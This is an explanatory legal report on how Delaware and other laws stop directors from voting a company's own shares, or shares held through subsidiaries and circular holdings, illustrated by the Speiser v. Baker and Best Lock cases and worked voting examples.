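# Legal limits on companies voting their own shares through subsidiaries and reciprocal holdings

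## Shares, votes and how companies can come to own each other

Company law in most countries limits how directors can use shares in their own company. Directors can gain influence over such shares when the company buys them back, when a company under its control holds them, or when a partner company holds them in exchange for a similar stake in the partner. If the shares carry votes, the directors can use that influence to help secure their own re-election. American courts objected to this as early as the 1820s, and legislatures later passed statutes against it. Some laws remove the votes and others forbid the holding, and the details differ considerably between countries.

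### Who owns what

In *Persons, Things and Corporations*, the economist Iwai (1999) shows that a business company involves two layers of ownership, in which shareholders own the company and the company owns the assets. The company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. A shareholder owns a share, which is a bundle of rights to take part in certain decisions and to receive money that the company pays out. In Iwai's example, a shareholder who takes a gadget home from the company's factory is a thief, because the gadget belongs to the company.

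The same split exists within groups of companies. A parent is a company that controls another, its subsidiary, and each law sets its own test of control. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court noted that a parent does not own a subsidiary's assets merely because it owns the subsidiary's shares.

A company's property can now include shares in other companies. American companies generally could not own such shares until late in the nineteenth century, when New Jersey and then Delaware changed their laws. Most large American companies are now incorporated in Delaware. Under § 123 of the Delaware Code, *Powers respecting securities of other corporations or entities*, a company that owns shares may exercise "all the rights, powers and privileges of ownership", including voting.

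### Who votes

Shareholders elect directors, who run the company or supervise the people who do. The usual justification for this power is that shareholders' gains and losses depend on what is left after everyone with a fixed claim on the company is paid. The European Commission's *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union* (2007) opens with a 2002 definition by a group of experts, under which control rights should go with the ultimate economic risk, in proportion to it.

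Delaware's default rules are a fair guide to how elections work. Section 211 of the Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*, requires an annual meeting to elect directors unless shareholders elect them by written consent. Under the default rules in the sections that follow, each share has one vote, and the quorum, or minimum attendance, is a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Directors are elected by plurality, which means that the candidates with the most votes take the available seats, whether or not they have more than half (Stuhlmiller, Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Annual Meetings of Stockholders*).

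If company A owns shares in company B, A's directors decide how to vote them, and A's own shareholders have no vote at B's meeting. In Delaware, the directors have this power because § 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, places a company's business and affairs under the board's direction. British law is more explicit. Section 323 of the Companies Act 2006, *Representation of corporations at meetings*, lets a company that holds shares in another send a representative whom it authorises "by resolution of its directors or other governing body". A's shareholders can complain about how the board used the votes, or elect a different board next year.

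This causes little trouble when an unrelated business owns the shares, but problems start when a chain of shareholdings leads back to the company where it began. Such a chain is called an ownership loop.

### Three loops

In the diagrams below, an arrow means "holds shares in".

A → A

The shortest loop is a company that holds shares it issued itself. These are called own shares or treasury shares, and they usually come from a buyback. Small holdings are routine. Kia, the South Korean carmaker, reports that it held 1,810,273 of its own shares at the end of 2025, or 0.46% of the total. Financially, such shares more or less cancel out, since the company would be paying any dividend on them to itself. The votes do not cancel out in the same way, because the board would decide how to cast them.

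A → S → A

Here A is the parent, S is its subsidiary, and S holds some of A's shares. A's directors use A's votes in S to choose S's directors, who then decide how S votes at A's meeting. S is a separate legal person with its own board, so the votes formally belong to S, but in practice S's directors are voting on the election of the people who chose them.

A → B → C → A

In a ring of three companies, each can hold shares in the next without controlling it. Lee, a reporter for the Korean newspaper *Asia Economy*, described the best-known existing example in 2021: Hyundai Mobis, a parts maker, holds shares in Hyundai Motor, which holds shares in Kia, which holds shares in Hyundai Mobis. The ring was still in place in October 2026, when Hwang (2026) reported in *현대차그룹, 순환출자 풀 승계 시나리오···실탄 확보 관건* that a purchase of Kia's stake in Mobis was under review as a way to undo it.

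A ring can also have only two members. Two companies that each hold shares in the other have a reciprocal holding, whether or not either controls the other. The Commission's report uses the term cross-shareholding for this and treats longer rings as a special case. Its survey of 19 jurisdictions found the practice lawful in all of them, subject to restrictions, but far from common. Sweden had the highest rate in the European sample, at a quarter of the companies examined.

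### What thirty votes can do

Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and no special rule applies. The directors control the votes of 30 shares because the company bought them back or a subsidiary holds them. Investors hold the other 70 and vote 60 of them in the annual election, where a rival group of candidates stands against the whole board.

If only the investors' votes counted, the challengers would need 31 of the 60. Because the other 30 votes go to the board, they need 46 of the 60, more than three-quarters.

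| How the investors' 60 votes split | Result with the 30 votes | Result without them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for the challengers, 10 for the board | Challengers win 50–40 | Challengers win 50–10 |
| 45 for the challengers, 15 for the board | Tie, 45–45 | Challengers win 45–15 |
| 40 for the challengers, 20 for the board | Board wins 50–40 | Challengers win 40–20 |
| 31 for the challengers, 29 for the board | Board wins 59–31 | Challengers win 31–29 |

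In the third row, the board wins comfortably even though two-thirds of the investors' votes go against it. The directors spent none of their own money to get this result, and if the shares came from a buyback, the investors' company paid for them.

The board can become unbeatable with less than half of the shares, because some investors never vote. At the same turnout, directors who controlled 47 shares would win even if every other vote went against them.

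Changing the voting standard helps less than one might expect. Nearly 66% of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, have some form of majority voting for elections with no rival candidates, according to Stuhlmiller and colleagues. Under majority voting, a director typically needs more votes for than against. In the example, investors would have to cast 45 of their 60 votes against a director to block that majority, rather than the 30 that would otherwise be enough. A director who falls short still stays in office as a "holdover" unless the company has a resignation policy.

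Removing a director between elections is harder still. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so an absent share has the same effect as a vote against removal. If there are 100 such shares, removal takes 51 votes. If the board controls 30 of them and another ten are absent, 51 of the remaining 60 would have to favour removal. If the board's 30 shares carried no vote, 36 votes would be enough, a majority of the other 70.

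### Two harms and two remedies

Levy and Szafarz (2016), in *Cross-Ownership*, identify two problems that arise when companies hold each other's shares. The holdings protect managers from outside control and make capital look larger than it is. These problems often occur together, but they harm different people and call for different rules.

The first is entrenchment, meaning arrangements that keep directors in office whatever the outside shareholders want. Outside shareholders are those who are not part of the loop, like the investors in the example. Judges recognised the problem long before companies had subsidiaries to vote their shares. In the Delaware case *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), Chancellor Allen traced the American decisions back to New York in 1826 and quoted an 1888 opinion by William Howard Taft, then an Ohio judge. Taft observed that dividends on a company's own shares go into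 the treasury and so benefit all shareholders equally, but that the votes would benefit only the directors. Letting directors cast those votes meant "entrusting to persons in power the means of keeping themselves in power".

The second harm is capital that exists only on paper. Two companies can buy new shares from each other with the same money, and both then report more capital although neither has more money to pay its debts. This conflicts with the principle of capital maintenance, which requires money that investors pay in for shares to stay in the company to protect creditors. The preamble to Turkey's rules, quoted by the law firm Erdem & Erdem, uses the term "fictitious capital".

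Lawmakers have two main remedies, a voting bar and a holding ban. A voting bar lets the holder keep the shares but forbids it to vote them. For example, section 160 of the Delaware Code allows a company to own its own shares, but gives those shares no vote and does not count them toward a quorum. A holding ban forbids the company to acquire or keep the shares at all. French law, as Iwai described it in 1999, forbade a company to own shares in another company that held more than 10% of its own. This was also a threshold rule, which is a voting bar or holding ban that takes effect at a fixed percentage below control.

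A voting bar deals directly with entrenchment. It takes the 30 votes out of the example and leaves the outcome to the other 70. The effect can be large in real companies too. In *Speiser v. Baker*, 42% of the shares in Health-Chem, a listed company, belonged to another company in which Health-Chem itself held 95% of the equity. Allen put the effect of silencing that block at a rise in the public shareholders' voting power from 40% to 65.6%. (The rounded holdings in his opinion would imply slightly more, about 69%.)

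But a voting bar has limits. It doesn't protect creditors, since the money spent on the shares is still gone. It also lasts only as long as the shares stay where they are. Delaware lets a company resell its treasury shares, and an unrelated buyer, even a friendly one, can then vote them. The bar also doesn't spread power evenly among the remaining shareholders. Each remaining vote carries more weight, so an investor with 36 of the 100 shares in the example would have a majority of the 70 votes that still count.

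A holding ban reaches both harms, at the price of forbidding some shareholdings that may have perfectly ordinary commercial reasons behind them.

### Majority-closed and fully closed loops

The effect of a voting bar depends on who can still vote. Suppose companies A and B have 100 shares each, and each holds 60 of the other's shares. This is a majority-closed loop, in which companies inside the group hold more than half of each member's shares. If all the votes count, A's board can re-elect B's board every year, and B's board can re-elect A's. The outside shareholders lose 60–40 even when they all agree. Iwai describes such a pair as companies that own themselves and are free of human control.

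That description holds only while the 60 votes count. Outside shareholders own the other 40 shares in each company. If the law bars votes on the 60, the outside shareholders hold all the remaining votes and can replace both boards at the next meeting.

Now suppose that each company holds all 100 shares in the other. The two form a fully closed loop, meaning that companies inside the group hold all the shares of each member. A voting bar shifts power from the directors to the outside shareholders, but this loop has no outside shareholders, so a bar would leave no one able to vote. Under Delaware's § 141, directors who do not resign stay in office until shareholders elect successors or remove them, so the incumbents would remain. A court can order an overdue annual meeting, but under § 211 only a shareholder or a director can apply for one, and every shareholder in this loop is a company the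 incumbents control.

Most real-world loops are neither. The Hyundai ring, for instance, is not even majority-closed. Kia reports that Hyundai Motor held 35.17% of Kia's shares at the end of 2025 and that all related parties together held 36.99%. Foreign investors held more than all the related parties combined.

The question is how far existing law prevents companies from owning one another to the point where no human shareholder has a say. It has become more pressing with the prospect of AI-run firms, legal entities in which AI systems make the business decisions, regardless of who formally holds office. If such firms bought each other's shares, the rules on own shares, subsidiaries and reciprocal holdings might break the loop of ownership, or they might leave nobody able to break it.

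## Shares that belong to the company: Delaware's section 160(c)

Section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law denies a vote to shares that belong to the company that issued them or to a business that company controls. Judges developed the rule decades before the legislature adopted it. When managers use a structure that the statute's wording doesn't cover, Delaware's judges still look to those older cases to work out what the legislature wanted to prevent.

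### From New York trusts to Delaware subsidiaries

The earliest reported American decision is *Ex parte Holmes* (New York, 1826), which involved a company that controlled its own shares through a trust. The court refused to let a company acquire stock "in any shape which its officers may wield to the purposes of an election", a passage that Allen quoted in *Speiser v. Baker*.

The words "in any shape" were apt, because companies tried to vote their own shares in several ways. Courts in Louisiana in 1867 and Massachusetts in 1869 dealt with companies that had used agents. A California case of 1869, *Brewster v. Hartley*, concerned shares that had been pledged, or offered as security for a debt. If the lender is the company that issued the shares, its directors may get to use the votes without the company owning the shares. Statutes gave shareholders the right to vote, and judges read into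 them an exception for the company's own shares.

Later in the century, American states put the rule into their general incorporation laws. Delaware's act of 1883 contained a version, as did the predecessor of the present law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law* of 1899. Section 24 of the 1899 act provided that shares belonging to the corporation "shall not be voted upon directly or indirectly".

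The 1899 act also nearly banned companies from holding their own shares. Under section 15, a company could not buy or hold its own shares, or accept them as security for a debt, unless this was necessary to avoid a loss on a debt already owed to it. A company could still acquire some of its own shares when a debtor could not pay, and section 24 barred the directors from voting them. Delaware has since dropped the section 15 restriction. Companies can now buy their own shares for any reason if they can afford to, so the voting bar applies to many more shares than it did in 1899.

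None of the nineteenth-century cases involved a subsidiary, because New Jersey did not let companies own shares in other companies until 1896, and Delaware did not until 1899. Directors could then have a subsidiary buy the parent's shares and vote them. They had a respectable legal argument for doing so, since a subsidiary is a separate legal person and the shares it buys would seem to belong to it rather than to the parent.

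Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, rejected that argument in 1934, in *Italo Petroleum Corp. v. Producers Oil Corp.* The parent owned 99% of the subsidiary, and the people in charge of the parent wanted to count the subsidiary's votes in a contest for control. The judge, Chancellor Wolcott, thought that counting them would be "carrying the doctrine of distinct corporate entity to an unreasonable extreme".

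The statute's wording had changed little since 1899, and "directly or indirectly" still modified the act of voting. As Allen later explained, Wolcott in effect applied the phrase to ownership instead. After *Italo Petroleum*, shares could belong to a company that did not hold legal title to them.

A 99% holding is an easy case, and the decision gave little guidance on smaller ones. In 1967 the legislature set a fixed test. If a company held a majority of the shares entitled to vote for another corporation's directors, that other corporation could not vote its shares in the company. Challengers no longer had to show that the parent dominated the subsidiary. Allen described this as a conclusive presumption, which means that the subsidiary could not vote the shares even if evidence showed it was independent.

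### The present wording

The legislature rearranged section 160(c) in 2021. The record in Open States' *SB 113* (2021) has the bill passing both houses without a vote against it, and the change took effect on August 1 of that year. In the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, the section now removes the vote from shares that belong to any of these holders:

- the corporation that issued them
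- another corporation, if the issuer holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote for its directors
- any other entity, such as a partnership, if the issuer holds a majority of its voting power or controls it in some other way

The issuer's control of the other corporation or entity can be direct or indirect. The section does not apply to shares that a company holds in a fiduciary capacity, for example as a trustee.

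Section 160 does not define "belong to". In *Haft v. Dart Group* (1997), the Court of Chancery called shares in the company's own treasury the classic example but added that the rule also applies to shares held in other ways. Chandler (2001), in *In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation*, quotes that passage and reads it broadly to mean that shares can belong to the issuer whenever it could control their votes indirectly through a chain of subsidiaries "or in some other manner".

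The phrase "majority of the shares entitled to vote" is much more exact, and it produces a sharp cut-off. Suppose company S holds 30 of the 100 shares in company A, and A holds 50 of the 100 voting shares in S. Half is not a majority, so the test lets S cast all 30 votes at A's meeting. If A buys one more share in S, S loses all 30 votes, not just a portion based on the size of A's stake.

The test also depends on the parent's share of the votes in the other company, regardless of how much capital it supplied. Under the test, a company that received nine-tenths of its capital from the parent in return for non-voting shares could still vote its shares in the parent, but it could not if the parent had supplied only one-tenth and received most of the votes.

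The 1967 version left out the words "directly or indirectly". Suppose A holds 60% of B, B holds 60% of C, and C holds shares in A. Since A itself has no shares in C, the 1967 wording did not stop C from voting at A's meeting, so a board could have escaped the rule by adding one more company to the chain. The legislature restored the phrase in 1970. Chandler quotes an official comment that gives second- and third-tier subsidiaries as examples of what the change was meant to cover.

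This test depends on control at each link in the chain, not on the percentages multiplied together. A's economic interest in C is only 36% (60% of 60%), but A controls B and B controls C, so C's shares in A have no vote.

Finally, the barred shares do not count toward the quorum. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, of which 30 belong to the company or its subsidiary, a quorum is 36, a majority of the other 70. If the 30 shares counted, a quorum would be 51. If investors with only 45 shares then attended, the directors could keep the 30 away, prevent the election and stay in office. Or they could send the 30 to the meeting and need only 21 other shares for a quorum. The exclusion rules out both tactics. Refusing to attend is an effective tactic in control disputes, and the litigation in *Speiser v. Baker* began with such a refusal.

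### Limits on buying the shares

Section 160 also restricts when a company may buy its own shares, a rule that protects creditors and has little to do with voting. A company may not buy its shares if its capital is impaired or the purchase would impair it, except for certain shares that it cancels afterwards. In practice, this means the company must pay out of surplus, which the Delaware Code defines as net assets minus capital.

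Capital in this sense can be tiny. If all of a company's shares have a par value, a nominal amount fixed in its charter, the board can set capital as low as the total par value. A company with ten million shares at a par value of one cent and net assets of $50 million may have capital of just $100,000. Its directors could then spend the remaining $49.9 million, the surplus, on the company's own shares without breaching the purchase limit.

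Directors who deliberately or negligently break the limit are personally liable for the full amount for six years, to the company and, if it becomes insolvent, to its creditors. But the limit covers only a corporation buying "its own shares". Section 160 has no equivalent for a subsidiary that buys shares in its parent, although it treats the two holdings alike for voting.

A company that bought back all its shares would have no voters left. Section 151(b) of the Code addresses this for redemptions by requiring that at least one share with full voting powers remain outstanding afterward, with exceptions for some investment funds and licensed businesses. A redemption is a repurchase under terms built into the shares, which allow the company to take them back or the holder to hand them in. Section 160 sets no similar condition for ordinary purchases. Section 151(b) also does not specify who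 must hold the last voting share, so it is unclear whether the requirement would help if the holder were a subsidiary that section 160(c) forbids to vote.

### How Speiser and Baker controlled Health-Chem

Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker built a loop that stayed just outside the majority test, and for some years it worked. Health-Chem was the only operating business in the group. The public held 40% of its shares, Speiser 10% and Baker 8%. The other 42% were in the hands of Health Med, a company with no other substantial asset. Health-Chem owned 95% of Health Med's equity through Medallion, a wholly owned subsidiary:

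Health-Chem → Medallion → Health Med → Health-Chem

If Medallion had owned 95% of Health Med through ordinary shares, Health Med would plainly have been a subsidiary and its 42% stake would have had no vote. The two men avoided that result by having Medallion hold convertible preferred stock instead. This stock received 95% of any dividends that Health Med paid but carried only about 9% of the votes. Medallion had an unconditional right to exchange it for common stock with 95% of the votes.

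Speiser and Baker each owned half of the common stock. If they split the rest equally, the position at Health Med was roughly as follows.

| Holder | Share of Health Med's equity | Share of Health Med's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Health-Chem, through Medallion | 95% | 9% |
| Speiser | 2.5% | 45.5% |
| Baker | 2.5% | 45.5% |

The pair could therefore direct 60% of the votes at Health-Chem, 18% through their own shares and 42% through Health Med's. But Allen put their share of the underlying business at less than 35%, and the shareholdings described in his opinion support that figure.

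The calculation has to allow for the loop. Let *p* be the public's true share of Health-Chem. The public owns 40% directly. It also has an interest in the 42% at Health Med, because 95% of Health Med belongs to Health-Chem, in which the public again has the share *p*. So:

*p* = 0.40 + (0.42 × 0.95 × *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.40 ÷ 0.601, or about 66.6%. The other third belonged to Speiser and Baker.

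The result may also explain why Allen puts the public's voting power without Health Med at 65.6%, lower than the 69% that the rounded holdings give. His figure is much closer to the public's share of the equity, and he may have treated voting power and equity share as the same.

### How the loop reached court

Speiser was president of all three companies. When Health-Chem's shareholders voted, he apparently directed Health Med's votes to secure the outcomes he and Baker wanted. None of the public shareholders had complained about Medallion's failure to convert its stock. Then Speiser and Baker fell out, for reasons not given in the opinion.

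Speiser and Baker were Health Med's only two directors. Its charter required a majority of each class of stock for a quorum, so either man could block a shareholders' meeting by staying away, and there had been no annual meeting for several years. Speiser asked the Court of Chancery to order one. On the figures above, his 45.5% and Medallion's 9% would give him 54.5% of the votes against Baker's 45.5%. He could then remove Baker from the board and have sole control of the 42% block in Health-Chem.

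Baker, who had helped to run the structure, responded by asking the court to declare that section 160(c) barred Health Med from voting its Health-Chem shares at all. Several public shareholders then applied to join the case on his side.

Allen ordered the meeting. The right to an annual meeting is close to absolute in Delaware, and the prospect of Baker losing his seat did not justify withholding one. The voting bar was a separate question because it concerned votes at Health-Chem, not Health Med.

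### Why the literal test failed

Baker argued that Health-Chem already held a majority of Health Med's votes "indirectly", because it could convert the preferred stock at any time. Speiser answered that the statute refers to shares entitled to vote now. Until someone converted the preferred stock, it carried only 9% of the votes, which was short of a majority.

Allen agreed with Speiser on this point. Lawyers plan company structures around the exact terms of the corporation statute. He reasoned that people who comply with those terms should not have to guess whether a judge will later find a broader restriction. "Entitled to vote" is a technical phrase, and Health Med's charter settled how many votes each class had.

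That did not win Speiser the case, because the majority test bars certain holders from voting without entitling all others to vote. The same section barred votes on shares "belonging to the corporation", a phrase with no precise technical meaning. Allen therefore interpreted it in light of its purpose, which is why his opinion goes back to 1826.

Speiser argued that the legislature's 1967 change had made the majority test the only way to decide whether a subsidiary's shares lost their votes, so a parent with 9% was safe. Allen read the test as adding to the older rule without replacing it. Shares held by a majority-owned subsidiary lost their votes automatically, but if the parent's stake was smaller, the court still had to ask whether the shares in fact belonged to the issuer. He found nothing in the wording to suggest that the legislature had meant to create a safe harbour. A safe harbour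 would also have been odd, because the general words would still have covered schemes that used trusts or agents but not those that used subsidiaries.

On the facts that Baker alleged, the shares belonged to Health-Chem. Its 95% stake in Health Med was not materially different from the 99% stake in *Italo Petroleum*. Accounting rules required Health-Chem to record Health Med's Health-Chem shares as treasury stock. The investment did nothing for Health-Chem's business and only reduced the public's influence over the company.

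One can fairly object that Allen said planners should be able to rely on the literal text, then extended the rule to a structure that complied with it. After *Speiser*, if a company owns 60% of another's equity but 40% of its votes, its lawyers can't be sure whether the second company may vote the shares it holds in the first. The opinion gives no percentage of ownership below which shares stop belonging to the issuer. But its facts were extreme, and a court could confine the decision by pointing to the nearly complete ownership or to Health Med's lack of any real business of its own.

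The statute has changed since then. Allen interpreted wording that appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 106*, which puts the majority test and the words "belonging to the corporation" in a single sentence. The 2021 version lists them separately and adds the broader control test for "any other entity". LexBlog describes the change under a heading about stock held by non-corporate entities.

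A lawyer in Speiser's position could now argue that the legislature deliberately chose a control test for partnerships and kept the narrower majority test for corporations. An opponent could reply that the section still bars voting of shares belonging to "the corporation", and that the bill's official synopsis describes the amendment as a clarification. The reply seems stronger, because nothing in the synopsis suggests that the legislature wanted to restore votes that *Speiser* had taken away.

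### The duty of loyalty

Allen gave a second, independent reason for letting Baker's claim go ahead. Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to use the powers of their office for the benefit of the company and its shareholders and not for themselves. When judges apply this duty, they disregard the kind of technicalities they respect when applying the statute, and ask whether the underlying arrangement is fair.

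The power at issue was the right to convert. If Health-Chem had made Medallion use it, the majority test would have barred Health Med from voting its 42%. On the facts alleged, the delay did not benefit Health-Chem and helped only Speiser (and Baker, while the two were still allies), because it stopped public shareholders from electing a board that the two men did not support.

Allen accepted that Speiser might know better than the public who should run the business, but thought this irrelevant. Shareholders are free to give some holders dominant voting power, but Health-Chem's charter gave every common share an equal vote.

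If Baker proved his case, the court could order Health-Chem to convert the stock. That would have the same result as the voting bar without stretching the words "belonging to".

Speiser had asked the court to dismiss Baker's claim before trial, so Allen had to assume that the facts it alleged were true. He decided that those facts, if proven, would entitle Baker to a remedy. He did not find that Speiser had broken his duty, and did not yet declare Health Med's votes void.

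### Whose money paid for the votes

Two later opinions by the judge who decided *Speiser* tie section 160(c) to the use of the company's own money. They point to a narrower rule than the one *Speiser* could have led to, under which courts would strike out any votes that management can count on.

The first of them is *Uni-Marts, Inc. v. Stein* (1996). In the passages that Chandler quotes, the Court of Chancery said the risk behind such statutes is that a corporation's capital will be used to affect the election of its directors. The allegations in *Uni-Marts* did not amount to a violation of section 160. A year later, in *Haft v. Dart Group*, the court similarly described the "central evil" as incumbent directors using the corporation's capital to control how its stock is voted.

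This explains why Speiser and Baker could keep voting their personal 18% in Health-Chem. They were insiders and the votes kept them in power, but they owned the shares themselves. Section 160(c) also does not bar a friendly investor from buying 30% of a company and voting for its board every year. The board may be as hard to remove as one that votes 30% through a subsidiary, but the company did not pay for the investor's shares.

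The rule is narrower than its focus on corporate money might suggest. A company can invest heavily in a partner that holds its shares and still have less than half of the partner's votes. A challenger then can't rely on the majority test and would have to persuade a court that the shares belong to the company anyway. That argument was fairly easy to make with Health-Chem's 95% stake, but it would be much harder with a 30% stake in a partner that runs a real business.

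The court in *Uni-Marts* pointed to fiduciary duty for cases that section 160(c) doesn't cover, saying that it "remains as the background protection to shareholder interests". A board that complies with the section can still be liable if it uses company assets to control votes on the company's stock.

This backstop matters when a company resells treasury shares, because an independent buyer can vote them. Under the Delaware Code, the board can generally choose the buyer and the price, and its judgment of the shares' value is conclusive unless there was actual fraud. A shareholder who suspects that the directors picked the buyer for its loyalty must sue them for breach of duty. In *Best Lock*, Chandler allowed a similar claim to proceed over a block of shares that one company in a ring had sold to a business the directors owned. Because the directors were on both sides of the sale and had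 set up no safeguards, they had to prove that the price was entirely fair.

A claim for breach of fiduciary duty is a much slower remedy than a voting bar. Whoever counts the votes at a meeting can apply the majority test by checking who holds the shares and who controls the holder, without proving a motive. A breach claim requires a lawsuit, which can come too late. In *Best Lock*, the time limit had passed for claims about many of the earlier transactions.

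Someone also has to bring the case. The public held more than twice as many shares in Health-Chem, a listed company, as Speiser and Baker held in their own names, but the arrangement came before a judge only because Baker stood to lose his seat. If every shareholder had been a company that Speiser controlled, none would have had a reason to sue him.

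## When majority ownership runs in a full circle

Section 160(c) is easy to apply when it is clear which company is the parent. The subsidiary cannot vote its shares in the parent, but the parent can still vote its shares in the subsidiary. In a circle, every company is both a parent and a subsidiary. If A holds most of B, B holds most of C, and C holds most of A, the section might bar voting of one of the three blocks of shares or all of them. Chandler faced this question in *Best Lock* in 2001 and wrote that his court had to answer it for the first time.

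### How the Best companies formed a circle

Frank Best invented a lock system and in 1920 set up Frank E. Best, Inc. to make and sell the locks. Four years later he created a subsidiary, Best Universal Lock Company, and sold a minority of its shares to the public to raise money while keeping control. In 1928 he did the same with Best Lock Corporation, a subsidiary of Best Universal. By the 1990s only Best Lock made locks, and each of the two companies above it had one substantial asset, its majority stake in the company directly below.

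Russell Best, Frank's grandson, took over in 1994. A loan from the lock maker paid for the purchases that gave him 50.27% of the votes in the top company, partly through a family holding company called WEBCO. The next year he fired his father and brothers. Under the settlement that followed, the lock maker and a partnership that it largely funded bought out the family's shares. The lock maker also bought at least 146,049 shares in the top company from public investors. When the partnership broke up on August 25, 1997, and handed its shares to the partners, the lock maker's stake in the top company rose to about 54%:

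top company → middle company → lock maker → top company

The lock maker sold 23,000 of those shares to WEBCO the same day, reducing its stake to 49.5%. According to Chandler, the defendants did not dispute that they made the sale to avoid possible trouble under section 160(c).

In March 1998, Russell Best took all three companies private. He signed the consents at every level, acting for the middle company as a shareholder of the lock maker, for the top company as a shareholder of the middle one, and for himself and WEBCO as shareholders of the top one. The public shareholders had no vote and received cash, including $525.43 for each share in the lock maker. Best and his wife became the sole owners of the business.

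### One link or all of them

Former public shareholders sued, arguing that when majority holdings form a closed circle, none of the blocks of shares inside it can be voted. If so, the public had briefly controlled two of the three companies, and the sale of 23,000 shares had taken that control away.

| Company | Block held inside the circle | Plaintiffs' theory | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
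| Top company | Lock maker's 54% | No vote | No vote |
| Middle company | Top company's 78% | No vote, so the public's 14% prevails | Votes |
| Lock maker | Middle company's 79% | No vote, so the public's 20% prevails | Votes |

Chandler rejected the theory because the test in Section 160(c) is who holds a majority of the shares "entitled to vote", which may differ from a majority of all existing shares. The plaintiffs relied on that difference when they said that 14% of the middle company amounted to control, but ignored it when they counted the lock maker's 54% of the top company as a majority.

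His own reasoning started at the top. The top company controlled the middle company, which controlled the lock maker. The lock maker was therefore an indirect subsidiary of the top company, and its shares there had no vote. It held 54% of the top company's shares but none of the shares entitled to vote, so it was never the top company's parent. The circle of voting control had a gap in it, and nothing in the section touched the other two blocks. (The lock maker also held some shares in the middle company, its direct parent, and those lost their votes under the ordinary rule.)

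He thought the purpose of the section supported the same conclusion. Barring the lock maker's block from voting already stopped the top company's directors from using it to re-elect themselves. Barring the other two blocks as well would have deprived the top company of control of its only asset and given a windfall to small groups of public investors in the other two companies.

The opinion overstates the loss to the top company's public shareholders. It describes them as losing the value of their investment, but shares without votes still receive dividends and part of the price when somebody buys the company. These shareholders would have lost control, and with it the extra value a controlling stake usually carries, but kept the rest of their investment's value.

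### How the voting bar helped Russell Best

Because the lock maker could not vote its 54% of the top company's shares, only the other 46% could be voted. Russell Best owned or controlled about 28% of the shares, which gave him 61% of the votes. He could therefore elect the top company's board, which voted 78% of the middle company's shares. The middle company's board voted 79% of the lock maker's shares. Chandler said that section 160(c) had turned less than 30% of one company's equity into control of all three, and called the result consistent with the section's language and purpose.

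His financial interest was much smaller than his control. Let the lock business be worth 1, and let *L* be the value of the lock maker including its stake in the top company. The top company is worth 0.78 × 0.79 × *L*, or about 0.616*L*. So:

*L* = 1 + (0.54 × 0.616 × *L*)

This gives *L* ≈ 1.50 and a value of about 0.92 for the top company. Russell Best's 28% of that is about 0.26, or roughly a quarter of the lock business. (The lock maker's shares in the middle company would raise the figure slightly.)

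Russell Best gained much of his control through share purchases made with the company's money. Each share in the top company that the lock maker bought from an investor could no longer be voted, so Best's own shares made up a larger fraction of the remaining votes. The purchases therefore increased his voting power without his needing to vote the purchased shares.

In a footnote to the opinion, Chandler considered a hypothetical director who owns 25% of a public company and has the company's 90%-owned subsidiary buy 51% of the parent's shares. The subsidiary cannot vote those shares, so the director's 25% is a majority of the 49% that can still vote. Chandler accepted that the section requires this result, and added that the director might well have breached the duty of loyalty by causing it.

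Part of the *Best Lock* case also survived because of that duty. The sale of the 23,000 shares had little effect on control, raising Russell Best's share of the top company's votes from about 61% to about 64% on the rounded figures. But the price may have been too low. Although the lock maker's 54% block carried no votes while the lock maker held it, an outside buyer could have voted all of it and taken control of the top company and everything below. The lock maker instead sold part of the block to its own directors' company at a modest premium. Chandler let the loyalty claim over the sale proceed without deciding whether the Bests had done wrong.

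### The partnership with 87% and no vote

The court left open a question about the partnership that helped to buy out the family. Its partners were the lock maker, Russell Best and WEBCO. The lock maker paid cash for 87% of the partnership but got no vote. Russell Best paid for his part by having the lock maker release the collateral he had given for his 1994 loan, and he controlled how the partnership voted its shares.

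Those shares made up about 29% of the top company. With the 25% he owned directly, they gave him about 54% of the votes. If only the partnership's shares had lost their votes, he would have lost his majority, with 25 of every 71 remaining votes, or about 35%.

The plaintiffs argued that the partnership's shares belonged to the lock maker because it held 87% of the partnership's equity. The defendants answered that the lock maker had no say in the partnership and could not force it to dissolve and distribute the shares, since the other partners could carry on without it. This distinguishes the case from *Speiser*, where the company could have converted its preferred stock into voting control whenever it liked. But a structure in which the company bears nearly all of the cost and has none of the votes looks a lot like the one that troubled Allen.

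Chandler did not have to choose. The plaintiffs needed the partnership's shares to push the lock maker over 50% and complete the circle of majority ownership, but on his reading, the more shares the lock maker held, the more shares would have lost their votes.

The test for partnerships that Delaware added in 2021 might not settle the question either, because it depends on voting power and control, and the lock maker had neither. A challenger would probably still have to argue that the shares belonged to the issuer in Allen's broader sense of those words.

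### Two companies that each own 60% of the other

In *Best Lock*, the obvious starting point was the top company, which had controlled the other two since the 1920s, long before the lock maker bought shares in it. There is no such starting point when two companies have equal standing. The argument that follows is original to this report and derived from the statute's wording. No part of it is a court's holding.

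Suppose A and B, the majority-closed pair from earlier that each hold 60 of the other's 100 shares, are both Delaware companies. Under the majority test, B's shares in A lose their vote if A holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote in B.

Suppose A can vote its shares in B. It then has 60 of the 100 votes in B, so B is A's subsidiary and cannot vote the shares it holds in A. Only the 40 outside shares in A still carry votes. Since B holds none of the shares entitled to vote in A, it is not A's parent, and the section does not stop A from voting its shares in B, which is consistent with the starting assumption.

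But swapping A and B gives an equally consistent answer, in which B's block can vote and A's cannot.

No other answer works. If both blocks could vote, each company would have a majority in the other, and the section would silence both. If neither could vote, neither company would hold a majority of the shares entitled to vote in the other, and the section would have no ground for silencing either. In symbols, let *a* be 1 if A's block can vote and 0 if it cannot, and define *b* in the same way for B's block:

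*b* = 1 − *a*  
*a* = 1 − *b*

These are the same equation written twice. It requires exactly one block to vote but does not determine which.

The choice determines which company's outside shareholders control both companies. If A's block votes, A's outside shareholders elect A's board, and that board outvotes B's outside shareholders 60–40. Anyone with 21 of A's 40 outside shares then controls both companies. If B's block votes instead, that control goes to anyone with 21 of B's 40 outside shares.

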